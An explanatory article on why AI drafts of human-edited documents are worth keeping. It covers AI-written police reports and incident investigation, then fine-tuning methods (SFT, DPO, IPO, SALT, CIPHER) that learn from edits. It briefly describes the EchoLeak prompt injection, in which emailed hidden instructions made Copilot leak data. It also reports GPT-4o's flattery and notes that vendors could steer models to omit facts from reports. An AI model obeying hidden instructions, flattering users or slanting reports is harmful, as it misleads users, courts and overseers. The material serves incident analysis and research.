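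Investigators can work out what went wrong here without the draft, because an officer would not have made up the transformation into a frog and the film is audible on the recording. It is less clear which product produced the error, because the department was testing both Draft One and a newer tool called Code Four. FOX 13 does not name the product, while Vice's *An AI Generated Police Report Claimed a Cop Transformed Into a Frog* attributes the report to Draft One. A stored draft labelled with the software's name and version would show which product it was.

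A plausible error is much harder to trace. In 2024 prosecutors in King County, Washington, announced that they would not accept police narratives written with AI. Their memo, reported in Techdirt's *Prosecutors In Washington State Tell Cops They’d Better Not Be Using AI* (2024), cited an AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. Someone who wasn't there would have no reason to doubt that sentence. Officers can also misremember who attended an incident, so investigators can't tell from the mistake alone whether a person or a program made it. EFF also raises the possibility that someone says "yeah" only to show that they are listening, and the software treats it as agreement or even a confession.

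One of Axon's safeguards works much better against absurd errors than plausible ones. An agency can have Draft One insert absurd sentences in a draft, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and the officer must remove them before submitting the report. But an officer can find those sentences by skimming and still miss a plausible error, such as a mention of a colleague who wasn't there.

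### One changed preposition

Suppose Ortiz calls the police because her neighbour, Reid, has come to her door with a kitchen knife. The officer makes no arrest but writes a report with Axon's Draft One. (By default, Axon blocks the tool for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, though agencies can allow both.) The signed report reads, "Ortiz stated that Reid came at her with the knife." A prosecutor later charges Reid with assault. At trial, Ortiz testifies that Reid came to her with the knife, which he had borrowed and was returning. Reid's lawyer asks the officer where the word "at" came from.

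Ortiz may have said "at" that evening and changed her account since. If she said "to", the speech recognition may have transcribed it as "at", or the language model may have changed the word while turning the transcript into a narrative. The officer may have used "at" when adding details before the software generated the draft. Or the draft may have correctly used "to", and the officer replaced it with "at" while editing.

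The surviving records would narrow this down to different degrees:

| Record | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Final version | The officer signed a report with "at" | Where the word came from |
| Audio | Which word Ortiz used, if it is audible | Who changed it, if she said "to" |
| Transcript | Whether speech recognition misheard her | What happened to the word afterwards |
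| Prompt, including the officer's added details | Whether the officer supplied "at" before the draft existed | What the model wrote in response |
| Model version and settings | Which system to test for this kind of error | What that system wrote on this occasion |
| Draft | Whether "at" was there before the officer started editing | Where the model got it |
| Edit log | When the word changed, and under whose login | Why the person changed it |

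The audio matters most for Reid. If "to" is clear on the recording, his lawyer can show that the report misquotes the witness, with or without the draft. But the source of the error affects how far the court should trust everything else the officer wrote. If the officer replaced "to" with "at", he or she altered a witness's words, perhaps because of something Ortiz said off camera and perhaps to strengthen the case. If the software made the mistake, the officer was careless in overlooking it, and other officers' reports may contain the same mistake.

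If the stored draft has "to", the word changed after the software had finished, and the officer has to explain why. If the draft has "at", the officer did not introduce the word while editing. This doesn't fully clear the officer, because Draft One works the officer's own details into the narrative and Axon does not store them. When the transcript has "to" but the draft has "at", and the log shows that the officer added details, the word could have come from either the officer or the model. If the officer added none, and nothing else in the report described the approach as an attack, the word almost certainly came from the model.

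Without the draft, an investigator might run the software again on the same transcript, but this requires Axon's cooperation. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) writes for the civil-liberties group ACLU that outsiders know little about Draft One's prompt, any additional training, or its models, which probably change over time. Setting the "creativity" to zero also does not guarantee the same text twice, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed.

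Suppose the investigator gets access anyway and finds that the model turns "to" into "at" in 2% of runs. If officers miss half of these errors, the software would cause a wrong "at" in 1% of such reports. The investigator has to compare this with how often officers replace a correct "to" with "at". If they do so in 0.1% of correct drafts, the software is the more likely source by about ten to one, but if they do so in 5%, the officer is more likely by about five to one. An agency that has never kept drafts can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. Even with a reliable rate, the investigator would have only a probability for reports of this kind, which is weak evidence against a particular officer.

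An edit log would add the order and timing of the changes. By comparing the draft with the final version, an investigator can see that "to" became "at", but not whether the officer made the change on first reading or the next day at a supervisor's request. Axon's retention feature does not save this history.

### Records that other investigations need

Most of the same records also matter in incidents unrelated to police reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. It divides the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as an unclear request or a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, meaning visible flaws in how the agent handled information, made decisions or carried them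 out. It then matches each cause to the records that would help an investigator identify it. Some records help identify only one kind of cause, as a tool's error messages do for contextual factors, but the model's responses and actions help identify all three.

Adapted to documents that a person edits, their list would include:

- the full input, meaning the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any outside material the model received
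- the output of each component, such as the speech recogniser's transcript
- the model's draft and its reasoning trace, if it wrote out intermediate steps
- the exact version of the model and the surrounding software, with a log of recent changes
- settings such as the temperature and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws
- the tools the model used, what they returned and any errors
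- times and identifiers that link all of these to one session
- the final version and a record of who edited it

The last item is an addition to Ezell and colleagues' list, which covers what goes into and comes out of the AI system but not what a person later does to its text.

Two examples from Ezell and colleagues show why the output alone is often not enough. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which nobody could have confirmed from Grok's answers alone. EchoLeak, which researchers reported in 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe the attack but not whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's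 request or identified them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning traces to diagnose the failure properly.

Few outsiders see such records. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD take their incidents from news articles. An entry for the Heber City frog incident would therefore lack both the transcript and the draft, and might name the wrong product.

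Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest a longer initial period where incidents are more likely or could do more harm. As an example of current practice, they cite Anthropic, which stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days would be too short in the Ortiz case unless somebody realised within a month that the wording would matter. Police reports seem to need a longer initial period, since a dispute about one may not arise until the trial.

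### Questions that the draft leaves open

A draft containing "at" proves that the software produced the word, but doesn't show why. A reasoning trace may help, although Ezell and colleagues warn that such traces don't always reflect how a model reached its output. Even a developer with full access may be unsure why a model behaved as it did. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who has only a police report is unlikely to be able to explain why the software chose a particular preposition.

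A vendor's interests could explain some omissions from a police report. Stanley points out that companies selling report-writing software also sell other police equipment and may not want it to look bad. Vigilant Solutions, a maker of licence-plate readers, recommended in a training slideshow that officers leave the readers out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions later bought Vigilant and now sells an AI report writer. Stanley doubts that any company has yet trained its software to leave such things out, but argues that vendors have the motive and the means. If a plate reader was missing from a report, the draft would show whether the officer had deleted the reference. An investigator would need the prompt and the training records to learn whether the company had steered the model away from the subject.

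The draft also can't prove that the officer read it. Axon lets agencies require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words before submitting a report, but moving words around counts as a change. An officer could meet the requirement by rearranging a few sentences, so even a large difference between the two texts may not reflect careful review. The stored draft leaves out the planted errors because the software adds them later. The safeguards can also fail. EFF found that Axon had told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers get around them on at least three occasions.

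Timing can occasionally rule out a full reading. At 250 words a minute, a 700-word draft takes nearly three minutes to read. If the log shows that the officer signed 40 seconds after the software finished the draft, the officer did not read it all. A long gap is weak evidence that the officer read it, as with the dictated medical notes.

In the Ortiz case, a draft with "to" would at least show that someone paid attention to that sentence, because they changed one word in it, but a draft with "at" would not.

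## How much does the draft add when edits are used for training?

A stored draft can help an investigator trace a wrong word in a police report, and a developer with thousands of drafts and their corrections can try to train the model to make fewer such mistakes. The most common kind of training needs only the final versions. Adding the drafts has improved the results in most experiments so far, though often only slightly, and with an unsuitable method, adding them can make the results worse.

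### Training on the final version

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats the final version as the right answer to the input. For the Keppra note, the developer gives the model the transcript and the formatting instructions, and a program adjusts the model so that the doctor's corrected note becomes more probable. The program does this by reducing a number called the loss:

SFT loss = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

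Here x is the input, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the final version, and π is the probability the model assigns to each token given the input and the earlier tokens. The logarithms are natural. Suppose the model assigns "500" a probability of 2% after "Continue Keppra". That token adds 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. The sum in brackets is the log-probability of the whole text, so a lower loss means the model assigns the final version a higher probability.

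The draft does not appear in the loss formula, so the loss is the same whether the model originally wrote "one pump", "50 mg" or the correct dose. Raising the probability of "500" does lower the probability of other tokens, probably including "one", but this is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1.

### Training on the pair

Preference optimisation uses both the draft and the edit. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known method, DPO. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used its scores, called rewards, to train the language model. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

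It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. Two quantities record what training has changed:

Δw = log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)

Δl = log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)

Here y_w is the preferred text (the "winner", in this case the final version), y_l is the other text (the "loser", in this case the draft), π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. Δw is therefore the rise in the final version's log-probability since training began, and Δl is the rise in the draft's. The loss is:

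DPO loss = −log σ(β(Δw − Δl))

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The formula comes from a standard model of human choice, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between the two answers' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues proved that β times the change in log-probability can replace the reward.

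The DPO loss always falls when the gap between Δw and Δl widens, however wide it already is. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets a target for the gap:

IPO loss = (Δw − Δl − 1/(2β))²

If β is 0.1, the target is 1/(0.2) = 5. At that point the final version has become e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to the draft as it was before training. Here are three possible results for the Keppra note:

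| Change in final version's log-probability (Δw) | Change in draft's log-probability (Δl) | Gap | IPO loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +5 | 1 | (1 − 5)² = 16 | 0.64 |
| +6 | +1 | 5 | (5 − 5)² = 0 | 0.47 |
| −1 | −6 | 5 | (5 − 5)² = 0 | 0.47 |

The first two rows have the same SFT loss because the final version gained 6 in both. Only a loss that includes the draft can differ between them. In the third row, the corrected note is less likely than before training, yet both preference losses are as low as in the second row.

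*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach an IPO loss of zero and still be more likely to produce the draft than the final version. If the draft's log-probability starts 8 higher than the final version's and training narrows the gap by 5, the draft's is still 3 higher, so the model is about 20 times as likely to produce the draft as the final version.

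### An early direct test

In 2024, Berger and colleagues trained TowerBase, an open multilingual model, with and without the drafts, using the 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian triples described earlier. The German set consists of Wikipedia sentences, and the Russian set comes from the localisation of Microsoft Office.

They tried five kinds of training: SFT alone, IPO alone, a combined loss that adds the SFT and IPO losses together, and SFT followed by either IPO or the combined loss. Only SFT alone leaves out the drafts. To score the results they used XCOMET and MetricX, neural networks that estimate the quality of a translation. A higher XCOMET score is better, and a lower MetricX score is better. These scores come from the larger XCOMET model (XXL) and from MetricX, both without a reference translation:

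| Training | German, XCOMET | Russian, XCOMET | German, MetricX | Russian, MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 | 1.42 | 8.16 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 | 0.95 | 5.33 |
| Combined | 97.51 | 93.73 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| SFT, then combined | 97.57 | 94.76 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

SFT followed by the combined loss beat SFT alone in both languages. On XCOMET, the gains were 0.56 points for German and 1.21 for Russian, both statistically significant. For German, SFT on the final versions alone had already added 2.26 points, so the drafts account for about a fifth of the total improvement on XCOMET and nearly half on MetricX. The order of training also matters. When Berger and colleagues used the combined loss from the start, the Russian model scored barely higher than SFT on XCOMET and slightly worse on MetricX.

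It's hard to know what half a point on XCOMET means to a reader. The best models scored higher than the human post-edits they were trained on, which scored 97.01 for German and 93.78 for Russian. The models may translate better, or they may have moved towards the kind of text that XCOMET scores highly. The second explanation is more plausible because the researchers used a smaller XCOMET model to decide when to stop training. Models trained with drafts also score better on MetricX, which wasn't used in that decision, but the paper doesn't include human judgments of the results.

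### Why SFT can make a faulty draft likelier

Berger and colleagues also measured how training changed the probabilities of the drafts and final versions, leaving out drafts that editors hadn't changed. SFT raised the probability of the drafts, although it didn't use them. For Russian, the drafts gained more than the final versions did.

Training on the final version can also make the draft more probable, likely because the two texts are so similar. Ten of the twelve words in the Keppra draft are also in the final version. Training raises the probability of "Continue Keppra", "BID" and "Follow up in three months", which all appear in the draft. "One pump" may become less probable, but that loss can easily be smaller than the gain from the rest of the draft.

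The researchers averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each text, so their figures are much smaller than those in the worked example. On the German test set, the average gap between the final version and the draft was 0.049 before training, 0.073 after SFT, and 0.150 after SFT followed by the combined loss. If both texts have 20 tokens, these gaps make the final version about 2.7, 4.3 and 20 times as likely as the draft. For Russian, SFT narrowed the gap from 0.161 to 0.133, but SFT followed by the combined loss widened it to 0.419.

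Training used the same averaging, with β set to 0.1, so the IPO loss had a target gap of 5 per token. No model came close to that target, so the loss kept widening the gap between the two texts throughout training, much as DPO would have done.

The best German model still gave the draft a higher probability than the final version in about 31% of test pairs, compared with 38% after SFT alone.

IPO alone worked for German because the untrained model could already translate into it. It failed for Russian because the untrained model often translated its instructions and ignored the source sentence. IPO's loss depends only on the probability of the final version relative to the draft. If the final version has a probability of one in a billion and the draft one in two billion, training can greatly widen that ratio and still leave the model producing something else entirely. SFT raises the probability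 of the final version itself, so the model first learned to translate, and IPO could then train it to distinguish good translations from slightly worse ones.

For German, IPO without SFT lowered the probability of both texts, as in the third row of the worked example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse than either. When they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

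The theory in the same paper links the problem to similarity between the two texts, which is a concern for edits because a final version usually resembles its draft. Adding an SFT term helps, but in the refusal test it helped less than removing the most similar pairs. Removing every pair with small differences would discard some of the most valuable corrections, such as changing "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus". But Razin and colleagues measured similarity from the model's internal representations and found that overlap in wording poorly predicted which pairs caused the problem, so a one-word edit is not necessarily a harmful training example.

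### Penalising only the words that changed

DPO and IPO train the model to make the whole draft less likely, including the parts that the editor kept. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), a paper on clinical summaries, notes that when an edit is small, DPO rewards many tokens in the final version while penalising the same tokens in the draft.

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) avoids this by comparing the draft and the final version word by word. In one example, the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the final version is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". A program aligns the two and matches "patient" and "aspirin". Training then makes "takes", "one" and "daily" less likely where they appear in the draft, and makes the words the editor kept or added more likely.

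For a kept or added word with probability p, the loss is −log p, as in SFT. For a deleted word, it is −log(1 − p). A deleted word adds 2.3 to the loss if its probability is still 90%, but only 0.1 if it is 10%. The developer can give each group of words its own weight. Yao and colleagues call the method SALT, for sequence alignment (un)likelihood training. They had to align stored drafts with final versions because their editing software didn't log keystrokes.

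SALT, which trains on the drafts as well as the edited text, was tested on summaries of medical conversations that doctors and scribes had corrected in their ordinary work. The training set had 1,279 triples from 70 notes by seven physicians. On ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words with the edited summary, SFT on the edited text scored 57.77 and SALT scored 58.39. A measure of shared medical terms rose from 61.02 with SFT to 62.13 with SALT.

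Yao and colleagues also counted how often the new summaries contained words editors had deleted from the old ones. SALT produced about 5% fewer of these deleted words than SFT did, but only 1% fewer of the deleted medical concepts. It also produced about 7% fewer of the words editors had added, though 7% more of the added medical concepts. The penalty makes the model only somewhat less likely to repeat its mistakes.

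In a separate comparison on GPT-2 (117 million parameters), SALT scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, SFT 0.381 and the better of two DPO runs 0.379. These results support the idea that penalising whole drafts wastes much of the information in an edit. However, GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and for privacy reasons only GPT-4 evaluated the summaries from real users.

Translation researchers had similar results. In *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2023) gave a positive weight to tokens in the model's output that also appeared in the same order in the post-edit, and a negative weight to the rest. Adding these markings to SFT on 7,000 English–German post-edits lowered the translation edit rate (TER) from 31.3 to 30.7, or about six fewer edits per thousand words.

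Not all of this benefit can be credited to stored drafts, because the researchers compared the post-edits with new translations that the model produced after each pass through the data, rather than with the drafts the editors had seen. When they tried a fixed set of translations instead, results improved at first and then got worse with further training. They suspect that fixed markings work only for very small datasets, which would fit SALT's success with 1,279 triples.

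The stored drafts did help in another way. The system that produced them was no longer available, so the researchers first trained their own model on the drafts to imitate it. This made the model more likely to make the mistakes that the edits corrected. With imitation, SFT on the post-edits reached a TER of 30.8, and adding the markings lowered it to 30.4.

### More recent comparisons

The advantage of using drafts has mostly held up since 2024, but its size varies enormously.

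The draft added little in a follow-up with real commercial data. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) used 123,518 in-house English–German post-edits from the software company SAP to train a model to translate ambiguous terms correctly. "Transfer", for example, has 27 German translations in SAP's dictionary, including one for data and another for physical goods. After SFT on the final versions, the model chose the right term 53.7% of the time. More SFT, with extra weight on the terms, raised this to 55.8%, and adding preference losses that used the drafts raised it to 56.3%. The last step added only half a percentage point, and the paper doesn't report whether that gain alone is statistically significant. An ordinary mixture of SFT and preference optimisation, without extra weight on the terms,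 reached only 54.6%.

But the drafts were needed to select the training examples. All 123,518 are sentences in which the machine had used one valid translation of a term and the editor had replaced it with another. A program can find these only by comparing the draft with the post-edit, so even the model trained on final versions alone benefited from stored drafts. *Actionable Feedback* also relies on selecting edits. SFT on raw edited hospital summaries made a model's output less faithful to the patient's earlier notes, and filtering the edits first largely prevented this.

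The largest gain comes from an experiment with human judges. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to highlight what they liked and disliked in 277 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages. The researchers trained it on the rewritten responses, with and without the originals, and people compared the resulting models' answers to new questions.

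They expressed the judgments as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger lead means more frequent wins. The untrained model scored 1383, SFT on the rewrites scored 1377, and further training on pairs of originals and rewrites scored 1612. That 235-point lead over SFT corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. The ratings come from only 263 comparisons among seven models, so the true lead could be much smaller or larger.

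This is good evidence that the original draft can matter a lot, but the setting favors that result. The model wrote the rewrites itself, so they may have contained little that it could learn by imitation. A doctor's correction can add a fact or phrase that the model would never have produced, and the model can learn that through SFT without the draft.

Results can also depend heavily on the loss. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same triples with SFT, DPO, or both losses together. A second language model played the user and edited summaries and emails according to hidden preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". In half of the tests it made only some of the changes it wanted in the training data. The researchers then measured how much a user who made every change still had to edit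 the trained model's output, as a ratio to its length in words. Lower is better:

| Task and edits used for training | No training | SFT | DPO | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, full edits | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Summaries, partial edits | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Emails, full edits | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Emails, partial edits | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

In every row, at least one method that used the drafts beat SFT, but there was no reliable way to predict which one. Training with both losses together cut the editing of summaries by more than half compared with SFT, but did slightly worse than SFT on emails with partial edits. On the first group of summaries, DPO alone did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO or with both losses also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions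 before scoring. Similarly, when CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on chains of small revisions, training sometimes made the model collapse, so they switched to a different preference loss.

None of these studies trained a model near the current frontier. The largest models had about eight billion parameters, and CH-Wang and colleagues say it's unknown whether their method would improve the best ones. There are also few human judgments of models trained on ordinary human edits, which is the evidence a hospital or translation company would most want. In one very small test, Yao and colleagues asked two medical students to rate competing summaries of 25 conversation excerpts. The students preferred a version of SALT that also reused older training data, so it's hard to tell how much the drafts contributed. *StalePO* (2026) continues work on the methods by applying token-level preference optimisation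 to post-edits of an older system's drafts.

### Why an edit may be a better preference than a choice

Developers usually obtain preference pairs by sampling two answers from a model and asking someone which is better. This can be hard to decide when, for example, one translation is more fluent but the other has the correct technical term, or when the two contain different errors. CH-Wang and colleagues asked several people to make such choices about the same answers and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. The kappa was 0.47, which indicates only moderate agreement.

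An editor revises an existing draft to improve it, so Berger and colleagues call post-edits "reliable preferences by construction" in their 2024 paper. Since editors normally leave acceptable passages alone, comparing the two versions also shows where the problem was, whereas a choice between two answers only shows which one was preferred overall. Most people who edit a draft also need the document for their own work, so they have a reason to get it right.

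An example in Berger and colleagues' 2023 paper shows why an edit is also more informative than a translation written from scratch. The English sentence is "To remove the highlighting, unmark the menu entry." The machine correctly translated "to remove" as "zu entfernen" but mistranslated "unmark" as "markieren", which means "mark". The independent human translation uses "auszuschalten" ("to switch off") in the first clause, so a word-by-word comparison marks the correct "zu entfernen" as an error as well as "markieren". Someone editing the machine's version would not need to change "zu entfernen", so the comparison would be more likely to mark only "markieren".

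An edit is reliable evidence only that one person wanted the text changed, perhaps for reasons of taste or legal caution, and nobody checks whether a second reader would agree. It also doesn't show how much better the new text is. Changing "one pump" to "500 mg" and changing "right arm" to "R arm" both produce a preference pair, and IPO sets the same target gap for each. Berger and colleagues suggest that a single target may also be wrong because, when two texts are nearly identical, a few words have to account for the whole gap.

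### What an unedited draft contributes

Editors had changed nothing in many of the 2024 training examples, especially the Russian ones. For these pairs the draft and the final version are the same text, so Δw and Δl are always equal and the gap is always 0. With β at 0.1, the IPO loss is always (0 − 5)² = 25 and the DPO loss is always 0.69. Training changes the model to lower the loss, but no change can lower the loss on these pairs. IPO on its own could therefore learn from only 4,027 of the 9,290 Russian triples.

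SFT can still use a draft that was accepted without edits, because it makes the accepted text more likely. Berger and colleagues kept these examples in the training data for that reason. If a doctor read the draft and found it good, the example is useful confirmation and may help keep the model from changing what already works, but if the doctor signed it without reading it, SFT will reinforce any mistakes in it.

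A developer who has only the final versions cannot tell an untouched draft from a carefully corrected text. SFT then weights the untouched draft's tokens the same as tokens the editor supplied. More than half of the Russian examples would have been the machine's own output, used to train a new model as if a person had written it.

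## When is the edited text enough on its own?

So far the aim of training has been one model that works better for everybody, but many edits show only what one person likes. Some people want summaries in bullet points and others want full sentences, and most edit the draft rather than say so in every request. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out to learn these preferences from the edits. Their method no longer needs a draft after comparing it with the final version. Later work on the same problem helps explain when a developer could do without the draft altogether.

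### Turning edits into written preferences

CIPHER, a method from Gao and colleagues, writes a short description of what the user seems to like and adds it to the prompt. The user can read and correct the description. Gao and colleagues decided against fine-tuning because training a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing that the original model had passed.

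Suppose the user wants a summary of a Wikipedia article about Puerto Plata, a province of the Dominican Republic. CIPHER works in six steps:

1. It converts the article into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the content, and finds the five past documents with the most similar vectors.
2. A language model condenses the preferences stored with those five documents into one description.
3. The model drafts a summary that follows the description.
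4. The user edits the draft, for example by turning its paragraphs into bullet points.
5. If the edit distance is above a set threshold, the model compares the draft with the final version and infers what the user generally prefers in style and formatting. If it is below the threshold, CIPHER keeps the description from step 2, because a model asked to explain a nearly empty edit would conclude that the user has no preferences.
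6. CIPHER stores the description with the article's vector.

Late in one test, the stored description of what the user wanted for a Wikipedia article was "Concise and streamlined formatting, with bullet points and clear subheadings for easy scanning". The user actually preferred brief bullet points with parallel structure.

After step 6, CIPHER no longer needs the original output or the edited text. Deleting both saves storage, but if the model misreads an edit, nobody can go back to them and try again.

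In the tests, GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each of five kinds of document to summarise and four kinds of email. Its preferences included news stories retold for young children and film reviews in question-and-answer form. It first decided whether a draft was acceptable and edited only those that weren't, because GPT-4 always changed something when asked to edit straight away. The score was the total edit distance in tokens over 200 requests, including early mistakes, since there was no separate training period.

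| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past drafts and their edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

With another way of computing the vectors, CIPHER's total for emails fell to 8,391, 73% less than with no learning. Putting the past drafts and edits themselves in the prompt gave the model more information than CIPHER's short descriptions did, but it helped less with summaries, didn't help with emails, and used roughly three to six times as many tokens. A stored draft may therefore be of little use until something has worked out what the edit means.

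CIPHER is supposed to work by finding similar past documents, but that can't explain much of its improvement on emails. Only about 26% of the emails it retrieved were of the right kind, and with four kinds, chance alone would give 25%. Perhaps CIPHER gradually collected descriptions that suited several kinds of email, since it keeps any description that led to an acceptable draft.

CIPHER infers only general style and formatting preferences, so it isn't meant to learn from a correction such as changing "one pump" to "500 mg". Real feedback often mixes lasting preferences with corrections that apply to one document. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to split a user's comments into separate rules and predict which would apply to later requests. Their method scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than the best alternative on three small models, though a language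 model wrote the comments.

### Learning from a person's own writing

Style can also be learned without any edits. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, had a simulated user write each summary or email from scratch. Their method, PROSE, inferred the user's preferences from these texts. A language model then rated how well new drafts followed the true preferences, from −2 (clearly contradicts them) to +2 (clearly follows them):

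| What the assistant used | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| Preferences inferred from the user's text alone | 0.65 |
| Preferences inferred by comparing it with one model-written text | 0.76 |
| The full method, with repeated comparisons and checks | 1.07 |
| The user's earlier texts, placed directly in the prompt | 1.37 |
| The full method and the earlier texts together | 1.49 |
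| The true preferences | 1.83 |

Adding one model-written text for comparison raised the rating by only 0.11, and each of the two ratings has a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07. The model wrote that text for this comparison, and the user never saw it. The text is there to show how the model normally writes, so any typical output will do. Running the model again is therefore a reasonable substitute for a lost draft when the goal is to learn style, although Reid's lawyer could not use the new output to find out where the word "at" came from.

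Simply showing the model the user's earlier texts worked better than PROSE alone, which suggests that finished texts can be enough to teach a model someone's style if that person wrote them without a model's draft. An edited draft still contains much of the model's wording, which a developer without the original can't separate from the user's own. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had the user write independently partly because a draft influences the person editing it. Emails that someone wrote before getting an AI assistant are probably a better guide to their style than emails they have edited since.

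### A target, a pair and a cost

Misra and colleagues returned to fine-tuning and asked what each part of an edit triple can contribute. SFT trains the model to imitate the final version and doesn't need the draft. Two other methods do need it. DPO uses the draft and the final version as a pair, and a developer can also use the edit distance between them, training the model to write drafts with a low expected edit distance.

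Misra and colleagues proved a theorem about each kind of training. The theorems compare a trained model with an ideal one, which keeps expected editing low without moving too far from the original model. They also assume that users tend to edit towards better text. For any two texts A and B:

chance of editing A into B ÷ chance of editing B into A = ideal probability of B ÷ ideal probability of A

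For imitation, the important quantity is the user's chance of turning a draft into the best possible text in a single edit. Call the lowest value of this chance, over all inputs and drafts, γ. A perfect editor has a γ of 1, and someone who rarely fixes everything has a γ near 0. Let D be the average distance between the original model's output and the ideal model's, on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). Then:

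distance from the ideal after SFT ≤ sampling error + (1 − γ) × D

More edits reduce the sampling error but don't change the other term. If D is 0.4, that term is 0.04 when γ is 0.9 and 0.36 when γ is 0.1. This is an upper limit, so the model may do better.

SFT copies the final versions, including whatever their editors left unfixed. Suppose a user wants summaries that are short and in bullet points, but fixes only the length or only the format in each edit. If half of the final versions are short and the other half have bullet points, a model that imitates them well will often get one of the two wrong. But every edit either shortens the summary or adds bullet points, and none does the reverse, so a method that compares each draft with its final version can learn that the user wants both.

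The theorem for DPO therefore has no term for unfinished edits. It depends instead on coverage, which is whether the pairs in the data resemble the texts that the trained model might produce. Misra and colleagues measure coverage with a ratio, C, which is large if a model can look accurate on the stored pairs and still be badly wrong on other texts. In the full version of the theorem, the number of edits needed grows with the square of C, so if C is ten times larger, a hundred times as many edits are needed.

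This proof gives only limited support for using partial edits, because one step assumes that the final versions in the data came directly from the ideal model. That assumption holds for a perfect editor, but not for someone who fixes only half the problems. The argument about direction still makes sense, but the theorem does not show that DPO works equally well however incomplete the edits are.

### Edit distance as a training cost

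To learn from edit distance, a developer first trains a program to predict it from the input and the draft. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with better scores, then trains the model to write texts with a low predicted edit distance. This method needs the draft even if the developer has saved the edit distance, because the program has to learn which drafts needed a lot of editing. It doesn't need the final version once the distance is saved.

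According to the theorem, this method needs more data if the cost follows a complicated rule or if the original model rarely writes anything like the ideal text. For example, if 1% of the original model's texts are ideal and training should make it write only those, one term in the formula for the required number of examples grows a hundredfold. Misra and colleagues conclude that learning from cost is the best choice when imitation and preference training would both do badly, the original model already writes good texts fairly often, and the cost follows a simple rule. They didn't run the method because the theorem's version always assumes the highest cost that fits the data, which is impractical to compute.

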